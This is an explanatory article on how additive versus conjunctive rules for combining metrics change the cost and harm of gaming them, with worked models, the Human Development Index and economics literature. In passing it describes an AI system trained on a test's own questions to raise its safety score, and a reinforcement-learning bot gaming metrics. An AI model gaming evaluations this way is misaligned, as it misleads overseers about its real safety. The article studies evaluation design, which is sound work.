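# Additive and Conjunctive Scorecards: How the Rule for Combining Metrics Changes the Incentive to Game Them

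## Two ways to combine metrics, and what gaming means

An evaluation that uses several metrics, such as a school inspection or a company's test of a new AI model before release, needs a rule for combining them into one verdict. An additive rule sums or averages the metrics, usually with weights, so a strong result on one makes up for a weak result on another. Testing specialists call this a compensatory rule. A conjunctive rule requires a good result on every metric. It either passes an entrant (the person, organisation or AI system under evaluation) only if each metric reaches its threshold, or scores the entrant by its lowest metric.

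The rule can decide who wins. Take an invented scorecard for two AI systems, with three metrics that each run from 0 to 100:

| | Accuracy | Reliability | Safety | Average | Lowest metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant A | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 40 |
| Entrant B | 70 | 68 | 66 | 68 | 66 |

A leads by 7 points on the average, but B leads by 26 on the lowest metric. If the evaluator requires at least 60 on every metric, B passes and A fails. Gaming a metric means raising it without the improvement in the underlying goal that it is meant to show. Which metrics A and B have reason to game depends on how the evaluator combines them.

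In symbols, let m₁ to mₙ be the metrics and w₁ to wₙ their weights, which add up to 1. The additive score is

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

An entrant that loses one point on the first metric gets back to the same score by gaining w₁/w₂ points on the second, wherever it stands on either. This trade is called compensation. The conjunctive rule comes in two forms, a score and a pass mark:

L = min(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ)

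Pass if m₁ ≥ t₁ and m₂ ≥ t₂ and … and mₙ ≥ tₙ

When every threshold equals the same number t, the pass mark admits exactly those entrants whose L is at least t, but the two rules still create different incentives. Under the minimum, each point gained on the lowest metric raises the entrant's score, while gains on another metric add nothing until that metric becomes the lowest. Under the pass mark, the entrant benefits only when it clears its last remaining threshold.

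An entrant's shortfall is the gap between its honest result and the result it needs. With a threshold of 60 on each metric, A has a shortfall of 20 points, all on safety. If the evaluator instead required an average of 70, only B would fall short. Its average would be 2 points too low, so it would need 6 more points in total, which it could gain on any metric.

Some evaluators mix the two rules with a gate, a requirement that an entrant must meet before the other metrics earn any credit. With a gate at 50 on safety, A would earn no credit for its accuracy and reliability, while B's metrics would add up as before.

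### From the average to the minimum

The average and the minimum are two points on one scale. The power mean, a formula with an adjustable exponent p, contains both:

M(p) = (w₁m₁ᵖ + w₂m₂ᵖ + … + wₙmₙᵖ)^(1/p)

When p = 1, M(p) is the weighted arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, M(p) approaches the weighted geometric mean, because its logarithm approaches the weighted average of the metrics' logarithms. For n equally weighted metrics, the geometric mean is the nth root of their product. As p falls towards minus infinity, M(p) approaches the minimum, because the smallest metric produces by far the largest term in the sum.

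For results of 90 and 40, the arithmetic mean is 65, the geometric mean is 60 (the square root of 3,600) and the minimum is 40. The power mean with p = −10 is about 43, already close to the minimum.

The exponent p determines how much an entrant must gain on one metric to offset a loss on another. With equal weights, an entrant that loses a small amount on metric i must gain (mⱼ/mᵢ)^(1−p) times that amount on metric j to keep its score. If the metrics are at 90 and 40, each point lost on the weaker one requires a gain on the stronger one of 1 point under the arithmetic mean, 2.25 under the geometric mean and about 5 with p = −1. Under the minimum, no gain is large enough. When p is below 1, the required gain also grows as the weaker metric falls. An entrant that drops from 40 to 30 can restore its arithmetic mean by raising the other metric from 90 to 100, but restoring its geometric mean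 would take 120, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. A soft conjunction is a rule of this kind, under which an entrant can offset a low metric, but only with increasingly large gains elsewhere as that metric falls.

The geometric mean is indeed soft. On the scorecard above, it gives A 69.9 and B 68.0, so A still wins, but by 2 points rather than 7. B overtakes A somewhere between p = 0 and p = −1. At p = −1, A scores about 64 and B about 68.

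### The Human Development Index

The best-known switch from an additive rule to a soft conjunction is the 2010 change to the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes to rate countries on health, education and income. For its first twenty years, the HDI was the arithmetic mean of three sub-indices, each scaled from 0 to 1. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2010* (2010) replaced this with the geometric mean because the old formula allowed perfect substitution, meaning that a country could make up any loss on one dimension with an equal gain on another. *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010), a defence of the change on the website of New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), explained that the new formula makes substitution imperfect, so the less a country has of something, the more it benefits from improvement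 there.

The effect on any one country is usually modest. In UNDP's worked example for 2010, China has 0.847 for health, 0.589 for education and 0.584 for income. The geometric mean of these is 0.663, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.673. Using the geometric mean lowers every country's value unless its three sub-indices are equal, and lowers it most in countries with uneven development. UNDP described the effect on ranks as only moderate.

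UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) apply the soft conjunction, a geometric mean, to the three main dimensions. Inside the education index, they use an arithmetic mean to combine the years of schooling that adults have completed with the years that children can expect. In 2010 UNDP used a geometric mean for that pair too. UNDP thought that children's expected schooling should make up for adults' low schooling, because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get all their children into school. An evaluator can likewise allow compensation within a group of metrics and restrict it between groups.

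The change drew heavy criticism, much of it from people who also disliked the old formula. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a reply to the defence, called perfect substitutability dubious but objected to the large downward revisions for many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* found that the new formula markedly lowered the value the index puts on an extra year of life, especially in low- and middle-income countries. This happens because, under a geometric mean, the credit for a gain in health depends on the country's income and schooling.

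The economist Sudhir Anand pressed this point hardest. In *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018), he argued that a year of life should count the same in a poor country as in a rich one, and recommended a return to the arithmetic mean. He also showed that a country with sub-indices of 0.5, 0.4 and 0 scores 0.3 on the old formula and 0 on the new one. If it raises the first sub-index to 0.8, the old score rises to 0.4 and the new score stays at 0. Zimbabwe's income sub-index was close to zero in 2010, when its income per head was $176 and the floor was $163. Martin Ravallion calculated that, with its schooling and income unchanged, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to match the score of the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo.

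Part of the trouble in Zimbabwe's case came from the floor, the value that counts as zero. A geometric mean is very sensitive to where each metric has its zero, so an evaluator who uses one has to defend that choice as well as the weights. Suppose the evaluator in the invented scorecard decides that 30 on safety is as bad as 0, and rescales the range from 30 to 100 to run from 0 to 100. A's safety score becomes 14 and B's becomes 51. The average still puts A ahead, 66 to 63, but the geometric mean now puts B ahead, 63 to 50.

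UNDP and its critics were arguing about what development consists of, and they said little about gaming. The case shows how a soft conjunction treats an uneven record, but it gives no evidence on whether countries would try harder to manipulate their figures under one formula than under the other.

### Goals, proxies and Goodhart's law

Gaming is possible because an evaluator can rarely observe what it cares about. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the usual terms. The goal is what the evaluator wants, a proxy is something measurable that stands in for the goal, and a metric is a measure that someone uses to make decisions. Every metric on a scorecard is therefore a proxy used to make decisions.

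Those consequences tend to spoil the proxy. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. The social scientist Donald Campbell observed, perhaps earlier, that people corrupt a social indicator more when decisions depend on it more. The version most people know today is Keith Hoskin's later paraphrase, that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure.

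Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which the link between proxy and goal can fail:

- **Regressional:** an evaluator who selects for a high score also selects for lucky error, so the top scorers are on average less good than they look.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the evaluator intervenes on the metric, or on something that merely accompanies the goal, and the goal does not follow.
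- **Adversarial:** someone with different aims exploits the metric, as in the (possibly legendary) case of the people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Gaming belongs to the adversarial variant, although people who game a metric often do so through one of the other three. The first two also affect honest entrants. All four variants concern a single metric. Manheim and Garrabrant remark in a footnote that several metrics follow similar dynamics. This is true of each metric taken alone, but it does not address how the rule for combining metrics affects the incentive to game them.

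### Gaming, improvement and specialisation

Entrant A's developer can respond to its safety score of 40 in three ways. The first is to train the system to handle dangerous requests better in general, which is real improvement because the metric rises as a result of progress towards the goal. The second is to train the system on the test's own questions, so that it behaves well on those and no better anywhere else. This is gaming, and a fresh set of questions about the same hazards would expose it. The third is to leave safety where it is and work on accuracy. This is specialisation, which may make the scores uneven, but each score still reflects how the system really performs.

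Whether an evaluator should object to specialisation depends on whether the evaluator's goal allows one strength to make up for the lack of another. A hospital may well accept a brilliant surgeon who writes poor reports, but it should not accept one who neglects hygiene. An additive rule is designed to let specialists pass, while a conjunctive rule rejects both specialists and entrants who gamed some metrics but remained weak on another. So if fewer entrants pass after an evaluator switches to a conjunctive rule, the drop alone does not show that the rule caught any gaming.

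Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, points out that a school system that weights reading and arithmetic at 50% each gives science and art a weight of zero. A school that moves hours from art to reading may leave its pupils worse off, but this isn't gaming in the sense used here, because their reading does improve. The remedy is to add another metric, even a crude one such as hours spent in arts classes.

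Some of Manheim's general advice on building metrics that resist gaming bears on the choice of rule. Diverse metrics help because they tend to call for different behaviour, so an entrant cannot easily fake them all. They help much less when one trick works on every metric. Testing more subjects, for example, is no defence against pupils who cheat on tests. The designer must also check each new metric for weaknesses. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how they would exploit a proposed metric before they adopt it. Secret metrics and random weights also make gaming less rewarding, but they make the scorecard seem somewhat less fair.

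He also advises designers to limit maximisation by asking for a good enough result instead of the highest possible one. A conjunctive pass mark does this for every metric, since points above the threshold bring no reward. But Manheim's examples show that thresholds cause other problems. When a regulation capped the duty hours of airline crews and made airlines log them, the airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as they could. An entrant that has cleared its threshold also has no reason to keep improving. Manheim discusses aggregation in general terms and does not compare a sum with a minimum, so his advice supports having several metrics more clearly than it supports either rule for combining them.

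### What theory, experiment and observation can show

The comparison depends on two quantities that a scorecard does not show. The cost per point is what an entrant spends to raise a metric by one point through gaming. The harm per point is the damage that one gamed point does to the true goal, and it can differ widely between metrics.

Given these quantities, we can work out in theory which rule makes gaming more costly or lets less harm through. The results hold for every case that fits the assumptions, and evaluators can use them to decide what to measure. But the theory doesn't determine the actual costs, and real entrants may not calculate as the model assumes.

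Experiments can change the combining rule and hold everything else fixed. For example, researchers can reward one copy of a language model for the sum of its scores on several criteria and another for its lowest score, then evaluate both on a separate measure of the goal that wasn't used in training. This is the cleanest way to find out whether the rule causes the difference between them. But a training run may have little in common with a school or a car maker, and the separate measure is also only a proxy for the goal.

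Observation covers real institutions with real stakes, over years in which entrants have time to find loopholes. But evaluators seldom change one thing at a time. In 2010, UNDP introduced the geometric mean in the same report that replaced several indicators and moved the upper and lower bounds. To isolate the effect of the formula, NYU DRI had to compute the index both ways on the same data. Such a comparison shows how a rule changes the scores for a fixed set of results, but not how entrants would have behaved had they known the rule in advance, which is the effect that matters for gaming.

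## What gaming costs under each rule

An entrant deciding whether to game a scorecard has to compare the value of a pass with the resources it would take to game the points. The combining rule affects the resources required because it determines which points the entrant needs. A small model, created for this reference and not taken from a published paper, makes the difference exact.

An entrant wins a prize worth V if it passes and nothing if it fails. Its honest result on metric i is hᵢ, and gaming raises that metric at a cost of cᵢ per point. The conjunctive rule sets a threshold tᵢ on each metric. The additive rule requires the weighted sum of the metrics to reach w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ, so an entrant exactly at every threshold just passes under both rules. The entrant knows the rule and its own costs, its gaming always works, and gaming one metric doesn't change the others. It games whenever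 it cannot pass honestly and the cheapest way to pass costs less than V. Linear costs are a simplification, but a common one. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) uses them and cites earlier work that did the same.

### The cheapest way to pass

Under the conjunctive rule, the entrant has no choice about where to game. It must close every shortfall, so its cost is

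K(conjunctive) = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ

where sᵢ is the shortfall on metric i, or 0 if the honest result already reaches the threshold.

Under the additive rule, the entrant only has to close the gap in the weighted sum:

D = w₁(t₁ − h₁) + w₂(t₂ − h₂) + … + wₙ(tₙ − hₙ)

To raise the weighted sum by one point through metric i, the entrant needs 1/wᵢ points on that metric, which cost cᵢ/wᵢ. The cheapest plan is to put all the gaming into the metric where cᵢ/wᵢ is lowest:

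K(additive) = D × (the lowest cᵢ/wᵢ), or 0 if D is zero or negative

Gaming the additive rule never costs more than gaming the conjunctive rule, whatever the pattern of costs, because an entrant that raises every metric to its threshold also raises the weighted sum to its pass mark. It can cost less because the entrant can gain points on the lowest-cost metric instead of higher-cost ones, and can use a surplus above one threshold to offset a shortfall elsewhere. If costs are linear, an entrant that falls short on at least one metric faces the same cost under both rules only if it has no surplus and every metric on which it falls short has the lowest cᵢ/wᵢ.

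### A worked example

For example, a scorecard might have three equally weighted metrics that run from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 60 on each. Without gaming, an entrant scores 50 on all three, 10 points below each threshold. Gaming the three metrics would cost it 1, 2 and 5 per point, respectively.

Under the conjunctive rule, the entrant pays 10 + 20 + 50 = 80 to game all three metrics. Under the additive rule, its average is 10 points too low, so it needs 30 points in total. It pays 30 to gain them all on the first metric, raising it from 50 to 80. Gaming is therefore worthwhile under neither rule if the prize is below 30, under only the additive rule if the prize is between 30 and 80, and under both if it is above 80. The entrant games 30 points in either case but on different metrics, which affects how much damage the gaming does.

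The evaluator could try to close this gap by raising the pass mark for the average from 60 to about 72, which would bring the cost of gaming up to 80. The entrant would then raise the first metric to 100 at a cost of 50 and the second by 15 points at a cost of 30. But an honest entrant with 70 on every metric would fail at that mark, although it clears every threshold of the conjunctive rule by 10 points.

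A better remedy is to set the weights in proportion to the costs. With weights of 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8, a point of the weighted sum costs 8 through any metric, so the gap of 10 costs 80, the same as under the conjunctive rule. But the evaluator has to know the costs and accept weights that reflect how hard each metric is to fake rather than how much it matters. The weights can also go out of date. If someone finds a trick that cuts the cost on the third metric from 5 to 1, gaming the additive rule costs only 16 with these weights, compared with 30 with equal weights and 40 under the conjunctive rule.

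### Caps, rising costs and soft conjunctions

An entrant can usually fake only a limited number of points on each metric. If the limit on the first metric is 15, the entrant has to fake the other 15 points on the second, and gaming the additive rule costs 15 + 30 = 45. Gaming the conjunctive rule still costs 80, because it requires no more than 10 faked points on any metric.

A tighter cap has a much larger effect. If the entrant can fake only 5 points on the first metric, passing under the additive rule costs 55, but no amount of gaming is enough to pass under the conjunctive rule. One metric that is hard to fake therefore protects a conjunctive scorecard against every entrant that falls well short on it. An additive scorecard lacks this protection because entrants can game other metrics instead.

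Each additional point may also cost more than the last, since the first few points are often the easiest. Let gᵢ points on metric i cost ½cᵢgᵢ². Under the additive rule, the entrant now spreads its gaming until the next point costs the same on every metric, which gives about 17.6, 8.8 and 3.5 points. This costs about 265, while the conjunctive rule costs 50 + 100 + 250 = 400. Only the ratios of these amounts are comparable with the earlier results. The additive cost was 38% of the conjunctive cost with linear costs and is 66% of it here. Rising costs narrow the relative difference because putting all the gaming on one metric is no longer the cheapest option. If gaming were equally expensive on all three metrics, this entrant would pay the same under both rules, whether costs were linear or rising.

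A soft conjunction falls between the two rules, and in this example it is close to the additive one. With linear costs again, an entrant facing a required geometric mean of 60 raises its first metric from 50 to about 86, at a cost of 36. Under the power mean at p = −1, the cost is about 44. These costs are close to the additive one because a soft conjunction penalises unevenness, and results of 86, 50 and 50 are only mildly uneven. It deters gaming more when the entrant starts with one poor metric. For honest results of 50, 50 and 30, gaming costs 50 under the arithmetic mean, 94 under the geometric mean and 180 under the conjunctive rule.

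### When gaming one metric moves another

All these figures assume that the entrant games each metric separately, but a single trick, such as getting the test questions in advance, could raise all three at once. If the trick costs 4 for each point added to every metric, the cost of gaming the conjunctive rule falls from 80 to 40, while the additive rule still costs 30 to game. If the trick costs 2 per point, gaming costs 20 under either rule, and the conjunctive rule loses its advantage. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) proves a general version of this for entrants scored by their lowest metric. If some mix of gaming raises every metric by more than the mix costs, scoring by the minimum does not prevent it, and the gain keeps growing with the amount of gaming.

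Gaming one metric can also lower another. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on Goodhart's law, uses the old story of a Soviet nail factory that was judged by the number of nails it made and so made them tiny. The essay argues that such trade-offs are the normal case, because most organisations have already made the improvements that harm nothing. Suppose that in the worked example, each point gamed on the first metric takes half a point off the second. The cost then rises from 30 to 60 under the additive rule and from 80 to 90 under the conjunctive rule. It rises more under the additive rule because the entrant had planned to game the first metric so heavily under that rule.

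When metrics conflict, the conjunctive rule protects fully against gaming only if the evaluator checks them all at the same time. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) compares an entrant that must pass every test at once with one that takes the tests in turn and can forget each test after passing it. In one example, passing two tests costs at least about 1.41 when the entrant faces them together, but at most 1.25 when it takes them in turn. The paper proves that the ratio between the two costs can be arbitrarily large. It also proves that the difference disappears when raising a feature's value never makes an entrant fail a test, which is true of the thresholds in the model above.

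The condition fails for banks. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) describes a bank that buys liquid assets to pass a liquidity test, then sheds them to improve its leverage ratio for the next test. It could not do this if the regulator tested both ratios together. When entrants can only fake, however, Qiu and Shan favor strict tests in a fixed order over testing everything at once. An evaluator that wants to admit no unqualified entrant needs tests stricter than its true criteria, and these also shut out some qualified entrants. In their model, testing in a fixed order lets more of the qualified ones through.

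### Specialists

Gaming costs less under the additive rule but is not necessarily more common. A specialist with honest results of 70, 50 and 60 has an average of 60, which meets the threshold of 60, so it has no reason to game the additive rule. Under the conjunctive rule, its second result is 10 points too low, and it must spend 20 to game that metric or fail.

The table compares this specialist with the entrant from the worked example, which is 10 points short on everything.

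| Prize | Short on all three, additive rule | Short on all three, conjunctive rule | Specialist, additive rule | Specialist, conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fails | Fails | Passes honestly | Fails |
| 25 | Fails | Fails | Passes honestly | Games |
| 50 | Games | Fails | Passes honestly | Games |
| 100 | Games | Games | Passes honestly | Games |

At a prize of 25, only the conjunctive rule leads to gaming. At 50, each rule leads a different entrant to game, and at 100, the conjunctive rule leads both entrants to game while the additive rule leads only one. An evaluator who wants less gaming therefore has to know the entrants' strengths and weaknesses. A conjunctive rule deters gaming most when entrants are weak on every metric and the prize is moderate. It creates new reasons to game when many entrants are strong overall but weak on one metric, as entrant A was with its safety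 result of 40.

The same problem arises when the evaluator publishes scores without a pass mark, but in this case Prost's results partly contradict the ranking of the two rules above. Suppose each point of the final score is worth 5 to the entrant. With weights of 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8, raising the weighted sum by a point costs 8, which is more than it is worth, so nobody games. If the evaluator uses the lowest metric instead, an entrant whose first metric is 10 points below the other two can raise its score by 10 at a cost of 1 per point, spending 10 to gain 50.

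Prost proved this in general. If the weights match the costs of gaming, entrants gain nothing by gaming a weighted sum. Under the minimum, they can still gain, but by at most the difference between their highest and lowest honest metrics. If the weights do not match the costs, the gain under the weighted sum is unlimited in Prost's model, and on a real scorecard it is limited only by the top of the scale. Equal weights do not match the costs here, since raising the first metric by one point costs 1 and gains 5/3. The evaluator can use the minimum without knowing the costs, but its guarantee holds only if some set of weights would have made gaming unprofitable. A weighted sum may therefore be better for an evaluator who knows the costs well, but it is riskier for one who does not.

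### Far below one threshold

Under the conjunctive rule, the entrant with honest results of 50, 50 and 30 would have to spend 10 + 20 + 150 = 180 on gaming to win a prize of 100, so it does not try. It does not even spend the 10 that would close its first shortfall, because missing one threshold earns no more than missing three. If real improvement on the third metric is also too expensive, the entrant has no reason to make real improvements on the other two either.

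Under the additive rule, this entrant can pass at a cost of 50 by raising its first metric to 100. If the prize were 40, it would give up under this rule too. An additive pass mark can therefore discourage entrants, but it does so through the total gap, and a single bad metric prevents an entrant from passing only if the other metrics cannot make up for it.

An evaluator might try to keep such entrants interested by paying part of the prize for each threshold they clear, but this brings compensation back. If the evaluator splits a prize of 90 into three payments of 30, the entrant that is 10 points short on every metric games the first two, at costs of 10 and 20, and not the third, which would cost 50.

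Work on pay contracts has found a similar all-or-nothing pattern. *Optimal Task Assignments* (Balmaceda 2016) models an employee with several complementary tasks whose pay depends on one combined measure of them. No contract gets this employee to work on only some of the tasks. In *Adverse Specialization* (MacDonald and Marx 2001), the employee can easily substitute one activity for another, but the employer needs them all, so the best pay scheme gives large rewards only for success on several activities. Both models concern where employees put real effort, so they support the logic of discouragement but provide little evidence about faking.

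Scoring entrants by their lowest metric can usefully discourage gaming when they learn by trial and error. If an entrant has equal results on all metrics, a trick that raises only one metric leaves its score unchanged, so it gets no sign that the trick is worth keeping. Under a weighted sum, the same trick raises the score immediately, and the entrant can add further tricks one by one. Prost gives the example of a bot trained by reinforcement learning, which under the minimum would have to find a way to raise every metric together before it received any reward.

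### Adding another metric

Manheim's advice to use diverse metrics has different effects under the two rules. In the worked example, adding a fourth metric with equal weight, an honest shortfall of 10 and a gaming cost of 3 per point raises the cost of passing from 30 to 40 under the additive rule and from 80 to 110 under the conjunctive rule. If gaming the new metric costs only 0.5 per point, the conjunctive cost still rises, to 85, but the additive cost falls to 20 because the entrant does all its gaming on that metric. The additive cost also falls to 20 if the entrant instead has an honest surplus of 10 on the new metric.

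Adding a metric to a conjunctive scorecard never makes it easier to game, but it doesn't make gaming harder for entrants that already meet the new threshold. It also gives honest entrants one more threshold to miss through specialisation or bad luck. An additive scorecard is as easy to game as the metric with the lowest gaming cost relative to its weight, so the evaluator can limit the damage by giving easily faked metrics little weight. In this example, the metric with a gaming cost of 0.5 is no longer the easiest target if its weight is below one seventh.

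Prost's simulations show how much the rules can differ when an evaluator adds metrics. They concern MagMell, a proposed network where scientists would publish freely and an algorithm would rank them. Its main metric is the recognition an author's papers receive from other researchers. In the first design, authors could raise their recognition by flooding the network with machine-generated papers, without lowering any other metric. Prost therefore added a metric for the share of an author's papers that receive any recognition. Other metrics include the level of trust the network assigns to an author's endorsers.

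On synthetic data, 20 generated papers raised a newcomer's rank by 9 percentile points when recognition was the only metric. The same papers lowered it by 8 points under the average of all the metrics and by 51 under their minimum. When a newcomer collected 400 endorsements from fake identities, its rank rose by 39 points with recognition alone and by 42 under the average, so averaging in the other metrics gave no protection. Under the minimum, its rank fell by 62 points. Groups of authors who endorsed one another lost rank under the average in nearly every test.

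These results do not settle which rule to use. The attackers followed fixed tactics and did not search for the best mix, and a small flood of five papers still gained up to 3 points under the minimum. Every attack in the comparison lost rank under the geometric mean, which also ranked honest authors more accurately than the minimum did. The correlation between honest authors' rank and their true quality was 0.57 under the geometric mean, 0.51 under the minimum and 0.62 under the average. Prost does not claim that the minimum is better than the geometric mean, and says the comparison needs repeating against attackers who choose their mix of tactics.

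## Harm per point: when each rule does more damage

When the prize is above 80, the entrant in the worked example fakes 30 points on the first metric under the additive rule and 10 on each metric under the conjunctive rule. Which does more damage depends on the harm per point. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) describes a consumer who spreads her spending across several credit cards to use less of each card's limit, which improves her credit score. She is no more likely to default, so the lender only loses some information. The paper also mentions hospitals that admit healthy patients to improve their scorecards, which can leave sicker patients untreated.

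### The same harms in two orders

Let rᵢ be the harm per point on metric i, in any unit that allows the evaluator to compare metrics. With shortfalls sᵢ, weights wᵢ and a gap of D in the weighted sum, as before, an entrant that games its way to a pass does this much harm:

H(conjunctive) = r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + … + rₙsₙ

H(additive) = D × rₖ/wₖ

Here k is the metric with the lowest gaming cost relative to its weight. The entrant considers only costs when deciding whether and where to game, so the harm doesn't affect its decision.

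In the worked example, gaming the three metrics costs 1, 2 and 5 per point. Suppose that in case A the harms per point are 1, 4 and 10, so the metric that costs least to game is also the least harmful. In case B the harms are 10, 4 and 1. The table gives the total harm from one entrant.

| Prize | Case A, additive rule | Case A, conjunctive rule | Case B, additive rule | Case B, conjunctive rule |
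|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 to 80 | 30 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Above 80 | 30 | 150 | 300 | 150 |

For prizes between 30 and 80, the conjunctive rule is better in both cases because it deters the entrant from gaming. Above 80, it no longer deters the entrant, and in case A it does more harm than the additive rule because it forces the entrant to fake points on the two metrics where faking is more harmful. With equal weights and equal shortfalls, an entrant that games under both rules does less harm under the additive rule whenever the metric that is cheapest to fake causes less harm per point than average. The average here is 5, and the cheapest metric causes 1 in case A and 10 in case B.

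### The break-even share

An evaluator usually faces many entrants, to whom a pass is worth different amounts. Suppose they all have the honest results and costs of the worked example, and consider those with a prize above 30. Let q be the share of them whose prize is also above 80. In case A, all of these entrants game the additive rule and do 30 units of harm each. Only the share q game the conjunctive rule, so the average harm is 150q. The conjunctive rule does less harm if

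150q < 30, or q < 1/5

With 100 such entrants, the additive rule allows 3,000 units of harm. The conjunctive rule allows 1,500 if ten of them have a prize above 80, but 6,000 if forty do. In case B the conjunctive rule always allows less harm, at most 150 units per entrant compared with 300 under the additive rule.

These figures count only the damage from the faked points. An unfit entrant that passes may do further harm, whichever metrics it gamed. If that harm is F, the condition in case A becomes q < (30 + F)/(150 + F). With F = 100, the conjunctive rule does less harm if fewer than 52% of these entrants have a prize above 80, and this limit approaches 100% as F grows. An evaluator concerned mainly with keeping out unfit entrants should therefore care more about how many it deters than about which metrics the others game.

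Specialists, by contrast, do more harm under the conjunctive rule. The specialist with honest results of 70, 50 and 60 passes the additive rule without gaming, but under the conjunctive rule it fakes 10 points on the second metric, which does 40 units of harm in either case. If specialists with a prize above 30 are as common as entrants that are weak on everything, the conjunctive rule can no longer do less total harm in case A with F at zero, because the specialists alone do more harm under it than all entrants do under the additive rule. The conjunctive rule still does less total harm in case B. This comparison treats the specialist's honest 50 as harmless, which it may not be.

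With the squared costs from the previous section, the entrant spreads its gaming over all three metrics even under the additive rule. This gaming does about 88 units of harm in case A and 215 in case B, while gaming under the conjunctive rule still does 150 in both. In case A, gaming costs 265 under the additive rule and 400 under the conjunctive rule, so the conjunctive rule does less harm overall if fewer than about 59% of the entrants with a prize above 265 also have one above 400. This limit is higher than one fifth because the additive rule no longer confines the gaming to the harmless metric.

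### Steering with weights and thresholds

Under the additive rule, the entrant games the metric with the lowest cᵢ/wᵢ, so an evaluator that knows the costs and harms can set the weights to choose which metric that is. In case B the third metric is the least harmful. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, a point of the weighted sum costs 10 through either of the first two metrics and about 7.1 through the third. The entrant then fakes 14.3 points on the third metric, at a cost of 71. This does 14 units of harm, compared with 300 under equal weights, and costs the entrant more than twice as much.

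The drawback of giving the first metric a weight of 0.1 is that the scorecard nearly ignores it. An honest entrant with 20 on that metric and 80 on the other two would score 74 and pass comfortably. If faking the first metric does so much harm because the metric tracks something important, the low weight also gives honest entrants little reason to improve on it.

Under the conjunctive rule, raising a threshold increases the cost of gaming for an entrant that falls short, but an entrant that games anyway has to fake more points. In case B, raising the third threshold from 60 to 70 increases the cost of gaming from 80 to 130 and the harm from 150 to 160. Raising the first threshold by the same amount increases the cost only to 90 but the harm to 250. The evaluator should therefore set the strictest threshold on the metric with the highest cᵢ/rᵢ, although a threshold of 70 will also reject honest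 entrants who score, say, 65.

Steering can increase harm if the evaluator's estimates are wrong. If the evaluator uses weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in case B, but faking the first metric costs 0.5 per point instead of 1, that metric has the lowest cost relative to its weight. The entrant therefore raises it from 50 to 100, closes the rest of the gap with 7 points on the third metric, and does 507 units of harm. Equal weights would have limited the harm to 300, and the conjunctive rule to 150. Misjudging the harms can also make steering worse than equal weights. If the evaluator sets the same weights but case A holds, the harm is 143, compared with 30 under equal weights.

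Both mistakes matter less under the conjunctive rule. A wrong estimate of the costs changes which entrants game, but not what each of them fakes. Because this entrant is 10 points short on every metric, it does 150 units of harm no matter which metric is harmful.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, built a smartphone app in Kenya that imitated digital lenders, which use people's phone behavior to decide how much to lend them. To measure how easily people could fake each habit, they first paid randomly chosen participants to change particular ones. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, outgoing communication than incoming, and the average length of calls than its variability. They then used these results to set the weights in linear rules that predicted traits such as income, and paid people whom the rules classified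 as, for example, high earners. When participants learned how the rule worked, its predictive performance fell by an average of 17% with standard weights but only 6% with the adjusted ones.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study that lists 1,557 participants, reports simulations in which adjusted weights could outperform the alternatives even when some of the cost estimates were wrong, so steering is not always as fragile as in the example above. But Björkegren and his co-authors measured accuracy, not harm, and did not compare their linear rules with a conjunctive one. They also found that some people, especially those who considered themselves tech-savvy, could game the app more easily than others. One set of weights cannot steer everyone to the same metric if their costs differ.

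Differences in people's ability to distort features are also central to Ball's theory. If everyone could distort a feature equally, whoever reads the score could subtract the expected distortion. When abilities differ, a high value may mean either a good candidate or a skilled manipulator. Ball finds that the most accurate linear score underweights some features to discourage distortion and overweights others to keep the score correct on average. Underweighting helps because data that people can manipulate become less informative when decisions depend on them more strongly, as Frankel and Kartik (2019) formalise in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. But Ball's ideal score minimises prediction error, so a harmless fake and a dangerous one count the same if they mislead the reader equally.

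### The loss from wrong weights

Wrong weights also do harm when nobody fakes anything, because they draw real effort away from what matters. In one simple model, this loss has an exact formula. An entrant divides a fixed budget among n metrics, and each metric equals its share of the budget, fⱼ. The true goal is a weighted geometric mean of the metrics, with weights vⱼ that add up to 1. Its logarithm is

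G = v₁ ln f₁ + v₂ ln f₂ + … + vₙ ln fₙ

This is highest when the entrant's shares match the true weights, so that fⱼ = vⱼ. But if the evaluator scores the entrant by a geometric mean with different weights wⱼ, the entrant matches those instead. Substituting fⱼ = wⱼ and subtracting from the maximum gives

Loss in G = v₁ ln(v₁/w₁) + v₂ ln(v₂/w₂) + … + vₙ ln(vₙ/wₙ)

This expression is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true weights from the scorecard's weights, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, and it grows without limit as the scorecard's weight on something that matters approaches zero. The next table shows the effect on the goal itself when the true weights are all one third.

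| Scorecard weights | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Fall in the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.009 | 1% |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.324 | 28% |
| 0.01, 0.495, 0.495 | 0.905 | 60% |

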